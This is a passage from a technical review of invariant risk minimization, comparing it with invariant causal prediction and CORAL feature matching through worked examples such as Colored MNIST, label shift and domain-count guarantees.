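One half of the proof assumes that w is optimal. With Φ fixed, no change in w can lower the loss, so Φ∇R_e(v) = 0. Multiplying by wᵀ gives wᵀΦ∇R_e(v) = v · ∇R_e(v) = 0.

Conversely, suppose v satisfies the equations. Take the simplest representation that can produce v, which is the single feature v·x with the classifier w = 1. A linear classifier can only rescale a single feature, and v · ∇R_e(v) is the slope of the loss with respect to that rescaling at w = 1. Since the slope is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling lowers the loss, so w = 1 is optimal in every domain.

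For squared error, each domain's equation describes an ellipsoid in the space of possible weights, and an invariant predictor must lie on all of them. Example 1 has two weights and two domains, so the ellipsoids are two ellipses. They intersect at (0, 0), the predictor that always outputs zero, and at (1, 0), the rule Ŷ = X₁. IRM selects Ŷ = X₁ because it has the lower prediction loss. If there are more weights than domains, the ellipsoids usually share a curve or surface, so singling out one predictor requires more domains.

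### IRMv1

With the classifier reduced to the number 1, Φ outputs the prediction itself. IRMv1 chooses Φ to minimise

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

For squared error, the derivative is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), so its square is four times D_lin. Because Arjovsky and colleagues write the penalty as a derivative, they can also use it with other losses, including cross-entropy. If a model has several outputs, such as one score per species, the same w multiplies them all.

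In classification, IRM penalises too much or too little confidence. In the first of the two countries, 80% of green photographs show a cow, and in the second, 90% do. A model that uses only the background and gives every green photograph an 85% chance of showing a cow is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second. Smaller scores would lower the loss in the first and larger scores would lower it in the second, so neither derivative is zero.

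Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, object that a zero gradient is necessary for a minimum but does not guarantee one. In deep learning the loss is usually not convex in the classifier, so a zero gradient may even mark a maximum. The objection is sound if w is a deep network, but it does not apply to the scalar w of IRMv1, because squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in a number that multiplies the output. However, the objective as a whole is not convex in Φ, even for linear models, so the result can depend on where training starts.

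### Estimating the penalty from batches

Each training step uses only a batch of examples, so its estimate of the derivative is noisy. Squaring that estimate makes the penalty too high on average, just as noisy covariances make the CORAL loss too high.

In Example 1 this bias would favour the wrong predictor and push the model towards X₂. The true penalty of Ŷ = X₁ is zero, but the average estimate from batches of 100 examples per domain, summed over the two domains, is 20. For the ERM predictor the true penalty is 0.69 and the average estimate is only 2.9, because its errors are much smaller and so its derivative is less noisy.

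Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by computing the derivative on two independent batches from each domain and multiplying the results. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expected product equals the square of the true derivative. Their sample code shuffles each domain's examples, then puts the even-numbered ones in one batch and the odd-numbered ones in the other. The product is still noisy and can be negative in a single step, although the true squared derivative is never negative.

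### How large the penalty weight has to be

For a predictor of the form (1 − a)X₁ + aX₂, the derivative in a domain with variance σ² is

2a[a − (1 − a)σ²].

The derivative for each domain is zero at a = 0 and at a = σ²/(σ² + 1), the best weight for that domain. At the ERM solution, a = 0.9375, the derivative is 0.586 in the domain with σ² = 10 and −0.586 in the other. The penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.69.

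The ERM predictor's penalty is small compared with the difference in loss. The rule Ŷ = X₁ has a loss of 30 and no penalty, while the ERM predictor has a loss of 1.875 and a penalty of 0.687. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for Ŷ = X₁ only if λ exceeds (30 − 1.875)/0.687, or about 41.

But these are only two of the possible predictors, and neither minimises the IRMv1 objective at λ = 41. The next table gives the weights that do when both can vary freely.

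| λ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Summed loss | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.1 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18.4 | 0.0024 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 26.9 | 0.0000075 |

At λ = 41, the best predictor still relies heavily on the effect X₂. Its weights add up to 1.19, so it overstates the contribution of X₁, which a smaller w would correct. It also captures only 58% of the noise in Y, which a larger w would correct. The effects of these two errors on the optimal w nearly cancel in both domains, so rescaling would gain little and the penalty is small.

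The weight on X₂ does not reach zero at any finite λ. Starting from Ŷ = X₁, moving a small weight a to X₂ lowers the loss by about 60a and raises the penalty by about 2,000a². For any finite λ, the loss therefore falls by more than λ times the penalty rises if a is small enough. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same behaviour in a more general analysis of such penalties. Terms like the leading one in IRMv1 shrink a shortcut gradually without removing it, whereas certain other penalties remove it entirely once λ passes a threshold. They also predict that IRM's effect can change abruptly or even reverse as λ grows, and they observed such irregular paths in experiments with small models.

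Very large values of λ are therefore normal. The sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues multiplies the loss, but not the penalty, by 0.00001, which amounts to λ = 100,000, though its noise levels differ from those used here. The penalty is also non-convex. In this example, it rises from 0.69 to about 111 along the straight line from the ERM predictor to Ŷ = X₁ before falling to zero. A path that lets the weights add up to more than 1 along the way avoids this rise.

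### Invariant causal prediction

In Example 1, IRM keeps the cause of Y and discards its effect. This connection to causation comes from *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), the method on which Arjovsky and colleagues built. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used data from several experimental settings to look for the direct causes of Y among a set of measured variables. They relied on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something interferes with any variable other than Y.

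They illustrate this with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more when experimenters have disabled some other gene than it does in undisturbed cells. Among cases with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, it no longer differs significantly between the two settings, so YPL273W is a plausible direct cause of YMR321C's activity.

ICP applies this idea to every subset of the variables. It regresses Y on each subset and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all domains. It reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If the tests are valid at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that the reported set contains only direct causes. The set can be empty when the domains are too similar to tell the subsets apart.

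The method has limits that IRM was meant to overcome. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. In an image, the variables are pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixel causes the label. IRM learns its features by gradient descent, so it can in principle construct the relevant quantity (the shape of the animal, say) instead of selecting it from a list.

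ICP also requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every domain. Example 1 violates this requirement because the errors of Ŷ = X₁ have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. With plenty of data, ICP would reject every subset. With only a hundred examples per domain it might do worse, because the regressions on X₂ alone and on both variables differ so little between domains that they would probably pass. ICP would then identify X₂, an effect of Y, as the cause.

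Arjovsky and colleagues compared ERM, ICP and IRM on larger versions of the example, with ten causes and ten effects. Four of the eight variants included hidden variables that influenced both the inputs and Y. IRM estimated the weights most accurately in all eight, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the inputs, so it rarely gave weight to an effect but often missed true causes. The test favours IRM because the data are synthetic, linear and built around the kind of invariance that IRM is designed to find.

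Linear versions of both methods can fail when the true relationship is curved. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) extends ICP because the true causes may not pass the linear test. Arjovsky and colleagues give the case Y = X², with X spread symmetrically around zero. X determines Y completely, yet the only invariant linear rule gives X a weight of zero.

### Which changes between domains are allowed

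The causal reading of IRM depends on a *structural equation model*, in which one equation per variable computes that variable from its direct causes and independent noise. The three lines of Example 1 form such a model. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, and each intervention produces a new domain.

Peters and colleagues allow a wide range of interventions on the inputs, such as fixing an input's value, shifting or rescaling its noise, or replacing its equation. The equation for Y, including the distribution of its noise, must stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the requirement on the noise by letting its variance change within a finite range, as in Example 1, as long as the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same and no variable causes itself through a loop.

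Under these rules, a predictor based on all the direct causes of Y is invariant almost by definition, because no permitted intervention changes the equation that relates Y to those causes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

Other inputs do not guarantee this invariance. An intervention can cut the link between Y and its effects, for example by holding X₂ at 10⁶. It can also cut the link between Y and an indirect cause, since if X₀ influences Y only through X₁, fixing X₁ makes X₀ useless for predicting Y. Leaving out a direct cause can also break the invariance. If two causes of Y are correlated, the coefficient from regressing Y on only one of them includes part of the other's effect, and that part changes with the correlation.

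The interventions on X₂ can be arbitrarily strong, so any fixed nonzero weight on it makes the worst-case loss infinite. In the linear case, Bühlmann shows that the coefficients of the direct causes are the ones that minimise the worst-case squared error over all permitted domains. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues similarly claim that a predictor is invariant across all permitted domains if and only if it has the lowest worst-case loss, and if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y.

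The invariance discussed here must hold across every permitted domain, but a learner can check only the training domains. If two training domains were identical, every set of inputs would look invariant across them. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes in a linear model with normally distributed noise if the interventions are varied enough. One sufficient condition is that each input is the sole target of an intervention in at least one domain, and that this intervention changes the input's mean. Few real datasets come close to meeting this condition. An intervention on an effect of Y can only rule out that effect. A predictor that looks invariant in training may therefore contain features that merely happened to be stable in the training data.

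The argument also fails if something acts on Y directly, as *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) notes. If one domain adds 5 to every value of Y in Example 1, the best prediction from X₁ becomes X₁ + 5 in that domain, so the true cause no longer gives an invariant predictor.

For images, it is not obvious which way the causation runs. If an animal's species causes the picture, the picture contains only effects of Y, and a predictor restricted to direct causes would have nothing to work with. In a dialogue at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one of the two speakers takes the opposite view, arguing that the labels in most datasets come from people who looked at the pictures, so the pixels cause the label and the relation between them should be much the same everywhere. But the speakers conclude that ordinary ERM also has a good chance of success on such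 tasks, given enough data and a large enough model. They see more need for invariance where the label does not come from the input, as when a model predicts the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray.

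## What does each penalty detect when both see the same data?

Unlike the CORAL penalty, the IRM penalty depends on the labels, so the two can push a model in opposite directions on the same data. Four kinds of change between domains show how this happens: changes in the variance of a cause, in the link between a colour and the label, in how common each label is, and in style.

The CORAL figures below use the version that includes the means, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/d + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²/d². The IRM figures are the squared derivatives from IRMv1, summed over the two domains. Figures without a named source were calculated for this report from these two formulas.

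### A cause whose variance changes

In Example 1, where σ² is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, CORAL penalises the cause X₁ because its variance changes. The same problem affects every linear feature built from X₁ and the effect X₂. Between the first domain and the second, the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20, that of X₂ from 21 to 41, and their covariance from 10 to 20. The variance of a linear feature aX₁ + bX₂ therefore rises by

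10a² + 20ab + 20b² = 10(a + b)² + 10b².

This is zero only if a and b are both zero, so no non-zero linear feature has the same variance in both domains. The table gives the penalties for three predictors, with the prediction as the only feature.

| Predictor | CORAL penalty | IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X₁ | 100 | 0 |
| ERM predictor (0.0625 X₁ + 0.9375 X₂) | 353 | 0.69 |
| Ŷ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

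The CORAL penalty is lower for the cause, X₁, than for the ERM predictor only because X₁ has the smaller variance. If both predictors are scaled to a variance of 1 in the first domain, the penalty is higher for X₁ (1.00) than for the ERM predictor (0.91).

Training with the CORAL penalty makes the model rely more on the effect, X₂, relative to the cause, X₁. Suppose the objective is the summed loss plus λ times the penalty on the prediction. At λ = 0, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are those of ERM, in a ratio of 1 to 15. At λ = 1, they are 0.009 and 0.357, a ratio of about 1 to 41. As λ grows further, both weights shrink towards zero, and the weight on X₁ shrinks faster. X₂ correlates more strongly with Y than X₁ does, so it gives the model more accuracy for the same variance.

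A non-linear network could also reduce the CORAL penalty to zero by keeping only the sign of X₁, because X₁ is positive half of the time in both domains. But the sign fails IRM's condition, because the average of Y when X₁ is positive is about 2.5 in the first domain and 3.6 in the second.

### A colour whose link to the label changes

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits in three steps:

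1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the image red if the label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

The digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. The table shows the percentage accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2019, averaged over ten runs.

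| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The grayscale model cannot use colour, so it shows what a network can learn from the digits alone. IRM came within about six percentage points of its accuracy without any information about which feature to ignore. ERM relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy exceeds the 85% that colour alone allows on average, so it must also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

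Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, repeated the test and scored each method by its accuracy in the worst domain. IRM reached 59.2% and ERM 17.2%. (In the later DomainBed tests, the two methods were almost level when model selection used only the training domains.)

#### The two penalties on digit and colour

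The 2019 comparison did not include CORAL, but its penalty is easy to calculate if the digit group and the colour are each coded as +1 or −1. If both labels are equally common, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both training domains, so neither has any CORAL penalty on its own.

Only the covariance between digit and colour differs between the two domains. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has a covariance of 2p − 1 with it, which is 0.5 for the digit and 0.6 or 0.8 for the colour. The digit and the colour are related only through the label, so their covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in the first domain and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in the second. This difference of 0.1 appears twice in the covariance matrix, so the squared differences sum to 0.02 and the CORAL penalty is 0.02/4 = 0.005. Dropping either feature removes the penalty.

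For IRM, take the best colour-only predictor on the pooled data. It gives the label that matches the colour a probability of 85%, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. In a domain where the colour agrees with the label with probability p, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is

1.735 × (0.85 − p).

The derivative is 0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second, and their squares add up to 0.015. For the digit, the probability is 75% in both domains and in the pooled data, so both derivatives are zero.

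The next table compares the best pooled predictors from each set of features. The loss is the average cross-entropy over the two training domains.

| Features used | CORAL penalty | IRM penalty | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.35 | 10% |
| Colour only | 0 | 0.015 | 0.42 | 10% |
| Digit only | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 75% |

With CORAL, the colour-only and digit-only representations both have zero penalty, so the choice between them depends on the prediction loss, which is lower for colour. A strong CORAL penalty would therefore tend to remove the digit, the one feature that still works in the test domain. IRM penalises the two differently, but the differences in its penalty are small. λ must exceed about 62 for the IRMv1 objective to be lower for the digit-only predictor than for the predictor that uses both features.

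Koyama and Yamaguchi note that the shape of the digit has the same distribution in every domain of Colored MNIST, so a feature-matching method could in principle find the right answer. However, the colour also has the same distribution in every domain when the labels are balanced.

### A change in how common each label is

In the earlier example, cows make up half of the source domain and 90% of the target. If the features are fully matched, a classifier that makes no mistakes in the source predicts "cow" for 50% of the target.

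Let t be the share of target animals that are cows and that the classifier calls cows. The other 0.5 − t of its "cow" predictions are camels. Camels make up 0.1 of the target, so it correctly identifies 0.1 − (0.5 − t) = t − 0.4 of the target as camels. Its accuracy is

t + (t − 0.4) = 2t − 0.4.

Since t must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, the accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%. The maximum of 20% that Arjovsky and colleagues give is therefore impossible, but their main point still holds. A classifier that learns the outline of a cow from the source would classify every target example correctly, but matching rules it out.

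#### Bounds on the error

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general form of this result. The paper is about fairness, so it compares groups of people instead of domains. If a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' proportions of positive labels.

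To prove this, let q be the rate of positive predictions in both domains. The error rate is then at least |0.5 − q| in the source and at least |0.9 − q| in the target. The two error rates add up to at least 0.4, however they are split between the domains, for example as 20% in each at q = 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound that also covers partial matching. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, and let d_Z be the same distance between the feature distributions. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

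source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

When cows make up 50% of one domain and 90% of the other, d_Y is about 0.38, so the bound with fully matched features is only 0.07. This is much weaker than the 0.4 from Zhao and Gordon, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. However, it does show how the constraint loosens as the features become less alike.

These results apply only partly to CORAL, because it matches only means and covariances. The features may still differ between domains in ways that let the model predict "cow" more often in one of them. But CORAL does penalise a feature that separates the classes perfectly if the class proportions differ between domains. Suppose a feature is 1 for every cow and 0 for every camel, and cows make up 50% of one domain and 90% of the other. The feature's means are then 0.5 and 0.9, and its variances are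 0.25 and 0.09. The CORAL penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.16 + 0.026, or about 0.19.

In domain generalisation, the effect of label shift also depends on where it occurs. If the training domains have different proportions of cows, the CORAL penalty conflicts directly with the prediction loss on the training data. This conflict doesn't arise when only the unseen domain has a different proportion, because nothing forces that domain's features to match the others, and the bounds then do not count against CORAL.

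The IRM penalty on the perfect feature is zero because predicting the label from it leaves no error in either domain. The blurry "cow-like" feature is present in 80% of cows and 20% of camels in every domain, yet the best pooled predictor from it has an IRM penalty of about 0.010, two thirds of the penalty on colour in Colored MNIST.

#### The term that training cannot see

A well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues is often used to justify feature matching. Leaving out a term for the limited amount of data, it says that

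target error ≤ source error + distance between the feature distributions + H.

The distance is the largest difference between the domains in how often two permitted classifiers disagree. H is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single permitted classifier can achieve. The papers call it λ*, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight. Feature-matching methods reduce the first two terms and usually treat H as a small constant.

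However, H depends on the representation. In Zhao and colleagues' example in which matching reverses the labels, H rises from 0 before the transformation to 1 after it. In the example with 50% and 90% cows, H is at least 0.4 when the features are fully matched.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that this is a general risk. Restricting a model to a particular representation leaves it with fewer possible classifiers, so the distance term cannot rise, but H cannot fall. Measuring H requires target labels, which an adaptation method does not have.

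One of their examples has two input coordinates, and the label is 1 whenever the second is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. But in the target, a classifier that uses the second coordinate gets every label right, while one that uses the first gets every label wrong. No method can determine which coordinate to use from labelled source data and unlabelled target data alone. With labels in both domains, the prediction loss and the IRM penalty would each show that the first coordinate is unreliable, but the CORAL penalty would still be zero for both coordinates.

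Johansson and colleagues also argue that adaptation does not require equal distributions. If the source contains every kind of input found in the target, a good source classifier can work in the target even when the frequencies differ. They tested adversarial training, which also matches feature distributions, with ordinary handwritten digits as the source and the same kind of digits, with some classes removed, as the target. Adversarial training did worse as the classes became more unequal, even though training on the source alone should have worked well.

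When the target digits also had photographs behind them, adversarial training helped if the label shift was small, but as the shift grew it eventually did no better than training on the source alone. Johansson and colleagues then kept the learned features and fitted a new classifier with target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a model trained entirely on the target, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits.

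Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern when they used adversarial training to adapt between three datasets of digits with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. Neither experiment used CORAL, so the results support the general argument about matching but don't show how large the effect would be for covariances.

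### Matching within each class

One reply to the problem of label shift is to compare cows only with cows and camels only with camels. The condition becomes

P₁(Φ(X) | Y = y) = P₂(Φ(X) | Y = y) for every label y.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call this condition generalized label shift. Under it, the proportions of cows and camels can differ freely, and a perfect feature always meets it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, the source and target errors of any classifier on these features add up to at most twice its highest error rate on any source class. For the blurry feature, that rate is 20%, so the two errors add up to at most 40%. They reach this limit, with an error of 20% in each domain.

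Class-conditional matching would also detect the colour in Colored MNIST. Among images with label +1, the colour has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64 in the first training domain, and mean 0.8 and variance 0.36 in the second. A CORAL penalty within this class would add the squared differences in mean and variance, 0.04 + 0.078, to give about 0.12, whereas the ordinary CORAL penalty is zero. The penalty on the digit would still be zero.

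#### Estimating the class proportions

In domain adaptation the target has no labels, so a method cannot sort the target examples by class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the source so that its class proportions match the target's, then align the target features with the reweighted source. In the example where cows make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, each source cow gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each source camel gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

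They estimate these weights from a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier uses the blurry feature, so it is right for 80% of each species. In the source, 40% of all animals are cows that it calls cows and 10% are camels that it calls cows. In the target, it calls 74% of all animals cows. The weights then satisfy

0.4 w_cow + 0.1 w_camel = 0.74

0.1 w_cow + 0.4 w_camel = 0.26,

and the solution is 1.8 and 0.2, as it should be. With limited data, solving such equations exactly can give very unstable answers, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that fit best. They added the weights to three existing adaptation methods and improved all three, with the largest gains where the label proportions differed most.

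The calculation is partly circular, because it assumes that the features already match within each class, which the weights are meant to help achieve. Even with the right weights, aligning the overall distributions does not guarantee a match within each class if the features mix up the classes. It does guarantee one if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains.

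In domain generalisation, all the training domains have labels, so a method can compare the classes without estimating weights. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues) proves that a model with no training errors also makes no test errors if its features match within each class across all training and test domains. But training can enforce this match only on the training domains.

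Galstyan and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST in which every domain has a different random colour code for each digit, so a network can memorise the codes of the training domains. The resulting features could match within each class across those domains, and a single classifier could be right in all of them. CORAL, IRM and class-conditional matching would then have nothing to penalise, even though the codes are useless in a new domain. Nearly all the methods they tried made the training domains indistinguishable but usually got more than 80% of images from an unseen domain wrong. The exception was a method designed to make features independent of the domain within each class, whose error fell to 9% at one penalty strength.

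#### Cases that class-conditional matching gets wrong

Class-conditional matching compares the distribution of features given the label across domains, while IRM compares the distribution of the label given the features. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that both could in principle solve Colored MNIST, where the proportions of digits and labels are the same in every domain, but they argue that class-conditional matching fails if the proportions of digits change.

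Suppose that half of the images in one domain show a high digit (5 to 9), compared with 80% in another, and that the label agrees with the digit group 75% of the time in both. The digit group then meets IRM's condition. But among images with label 1, the share of high digits is 75% in the first domain and 92% in the second. Class-conditional matching would therefore penalise the digit group, even though it is the feature the model should keep.

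The blurry "cow-like" feature, by contrast, is equally common among cows in both domains, so it passes class-conditional matching, but it fails IRM's condition when the proportion of cows changes. The examples differ because the species produces the blurry feature, whereas in Colored MNIST the digit comes first and the label is a noisy copy of the digit's group.

Zhao and Gordon restate Chouldechova's theorem that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier's predictions cannot satisfy both conditions when the label proportions differ. Choosing between class-conditional matching and IRM therefore requires some knowledge of whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

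### A style that differs between domains

In the last case, an object's shape is +1 or −1, both equally common, and completely determines its label. The image's brightness is always 0 in the first domain and 1 in the second, and adds no information about the label once the shape is known.

If the representation contains shape and brightness, the means differ by 1 in one of two features and the CORAL penalty is 1/2. Removing brightness reduces the penalty to zero without any loss of accuracy. The IRM penalty does not encourage this removal, because a classifier that uses only shape is optimal in both domains whether or not the representation also contains brightness.

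Leaving brightness in the representation can still cause errors in a new domain. For example, the rule "positive if 2 × shape + brightness is above zero" makes no mistakes in either training domain. No classifier can have a lower error rate, so the rule meets IRM's condition if the loss counts errors. It almost meets this condition with cross-entropy too, as the IRMv1 penalty is less than one ten-millionth when all the scores are multiplied by 10. But in a new domain with a brightness of 3, the rule classifies every object as positive and is right only half of the time.

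*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that invariance alone is not enough in classification tasks of this kind, where the invariant features contain all the information about the label. The paper adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation may keep. In the example, this would favour dropping brightness, because the shape is enough to predict the label. The paper also shows that linear classification needs much stronger restrictions than linear regression on how the domains may differ.

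CORAL removes brightness only because brightness differs between the training domains. If brightness had varied between 0 and 1 in the same way in both domains, the CORAL penalty would also be zero, and the same rule could fail at a brightness of 3.

CORAL also cannot distinguish a harmless style from a feature that the model needs in combination with another. Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate this with an extended version of Colored MNIST, which adds a blue channel that is switched on more often in some domains than in others. The label agrees with the digit group 75% of the time when blue is off and 25% of the time when it is on.

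A model that uses both the digit and whether blue is on can reach 75% accuracy in every domain, while one that ignores blue gets only 25% in its worst domain. This is true even though blue alone does not predict the label and so looks like a style. Feature matching has to remove blue because its frequency changes between domains. IRM's condition allows the model to keep it, since the label depends on digit and blue in the same way everywhere. In practice, IRM did not get close to the best possible result. Koyama and Yamaguchi report a worst-domain accuracy of 43.0% for IRM, compared with 17.6% for ERM and 59.4% for their own method, which penalises differences between the domains' gradients.

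### The four cases side by side

| Case | CORAL's response | IRM's response |
|---|---|---|
| The variance of the true cause changes (Example 1) | Penalises the cause and every other non-zero linear feature | No penalty on the cause; penalises the ERM predictor |
| The link between colour and label changes (Colored MNIST) | No penalty on colour alone or digit alone, so the prediction loss favours colour | Penalty of 0.015 on colour alone, none on digit alone |
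| Positives rise from 50% to 90% | Penalises even a perfect feature; a full match limits a perfect source classifier to 60% in the target | No penalty on a perfect feature; about 0.010 on one that is right for 80% of each class |
| A style differs but says nothing more about the label | Penalises the style, and removing it costs no accuracy | No penalty, whether or not the style stays in the representation |

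## How many training domains do the guarantees need?

A predictor can look invariant only because there were too few training domains to expose its spurious features. Several theorems give a number of domains sufficient to rule this out. Most assume unlimited data within each domain, so only the number of domains matters.

### Theorem 9: a guarantee for linear IRM

The main guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues give for IRM, their Theorem 9, concerns linear regression. It assumes that

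Y = γ·Z₁ + ε

X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ stands for the quantities with a stable relation to Y, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of them. Z₂ may depend on both Z₁ and ε in ways that change between domains, as an effect of Y would. The learner receives only the d inputs in X, which are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. Unlike the corresponding result for ICP, the theorem doesn't assume normally distributed data or particular kinds of intervention.

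Let r be the rank of the representation Φ, which is the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose one classifier on Φ is optimal in every training domain. By Theorem 9, the resulting predictor is then invariant across all permitted domains, provided that the training domains lie in *linear general position*. This means that:

- there are more than d − r + d/r of them; and
- for every non-zero list of weights x, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one for each domain e, span more than d − r dimensions.

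Let x be the difference between the learned weights on the inputs and the weights that produce γ·Z₁. If the classifier is optimal in domain e, then Φ maps the vector E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε] to zero. But a representation of rank r maps only a space of d − r dimensions to zero, and these vectors, one for each training domain, span more dimensions than that unless x = 0. The learned predictor must therefore be γ·Z₁.

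With d = 100 inputs, the first requirement gives these numbers:

| Rank r | d − r + d/r | Smallest number of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 90 | 11.1 | 12 |

(The definition of general position asks for more than d − r + d/r domains, while the theorem itself asks for at least that many. The table follows the definition.)

A representation that keeps more features needs fewer training domains, but the number it can keep is limited by how many are invariant. If only 10 of the 100 underlying features are invariant, the representation that keeps exactly those has rank 10 and needs 101 training domains.

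Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their examples support this. Example 1 has d = 2 and r = 1, so it would need four domains under the theorem, but two were enough to single out Ŷ = X₁. No number of domains that differ only in σ² would meet the second requirement there. For the predictor that always outputs zero, the vector from every such domain is a multiple of (1, 2), so the vectors span only one dimension. IRM rejects this predictor because of its high loss, which the theorem does not take into account. Their larger synthetic test, with 20 inputs, ten of them causes, used three domains, although the theorem would call for more than 12.

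Arjovsky et al. suspect that two domains often suffice because, in many problems, only the causal features can give the same prediction rule in both. They could not prove a version of Theorem 9 for non-linear representations.

### A model with invariant and spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what the solution of the IRM problem looks like when there are fewer domains. They studied classification with data made in four steps:

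1. Draw a label y, which is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. Draw d_c invariant features from a normal distribution with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every domain.
3. Draw d_s spurious features from a normal distribution with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the domain e.
4. Combine all the features into an input x by a function f that loses no information.

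This model suits both CORAL and IRM. Because η is fixed, the invariant features have the same distribution and the same relation to the label in every domain, so neither method penalises them. The model leaves out label shift and causes whose variance changes between domains, the two cases in which CORAL penalises the right feature.

If a single feature has mean ym and variance v, the log-odds of the label rise by 2m/v for each unit of the feature, so 2m/v is its optimal weight. A spurious feature therefore satisfies IRM's condition if m/v happens to be the same in every training domain.

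#### Why too few domains mislead IRM

Suppose there are two spurious features and two training domains. In the first domain, the features have means 2 and 1 for label 1, and each has variance 1. In the second, the means are 1 and 3, and each has variance 2. Neither feature has the same optimal weight in both domains. But the first feature plus three times the second has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first domain, and mean 10 and variance 20 in the second, so its optimal weight is 1 in both.

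A representation consisting only of this sum meets IRM's condition exactly. If the labels are balanced, it classifies 94% of the first domain and 99% of the second correctly. An invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 would classify 84% of examples correctly, so IRM selects the sum. But if the spurious means change sign in a new domain, the sum's accuracy falls to between 1% and 6%.

Such a combination is easy to find because each domain imposes only one linear equation on it. The weights p must satisfy

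p · μ_e = kσ_e²

for every training domain e and some constant k. There are d_s weights to choose, so a solution exists whenever there are at most d_s domains with linearly independent means. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the best solution of the IRM problem then always uses spurious features. They also prove that a predictor which uses nothing else can beat the best invariant predictor in every training domain where its combined feature is informative enough, as in the example. In their simulations, this remained possible until the number of domains was close to d_s − d_c.

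Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with more than d_s domains, every non-trivial linear solution uses only invariant features, apart from exceptional values of the means and variances. With 100 features, 10 of them invariant, this would need 91 domains, compared with 101 under Theorem 9. With 50 invariant features, it would need 51, compared with 53. They also note that the count in Theorem 9 grows with the number of inputs, which for an image is the number of pixels, even if a few features generate the whole picture. The IRM objective does not favour a high-rank representation, so Theorem 9 alone is not enough to determine when IRM's solution generalises.

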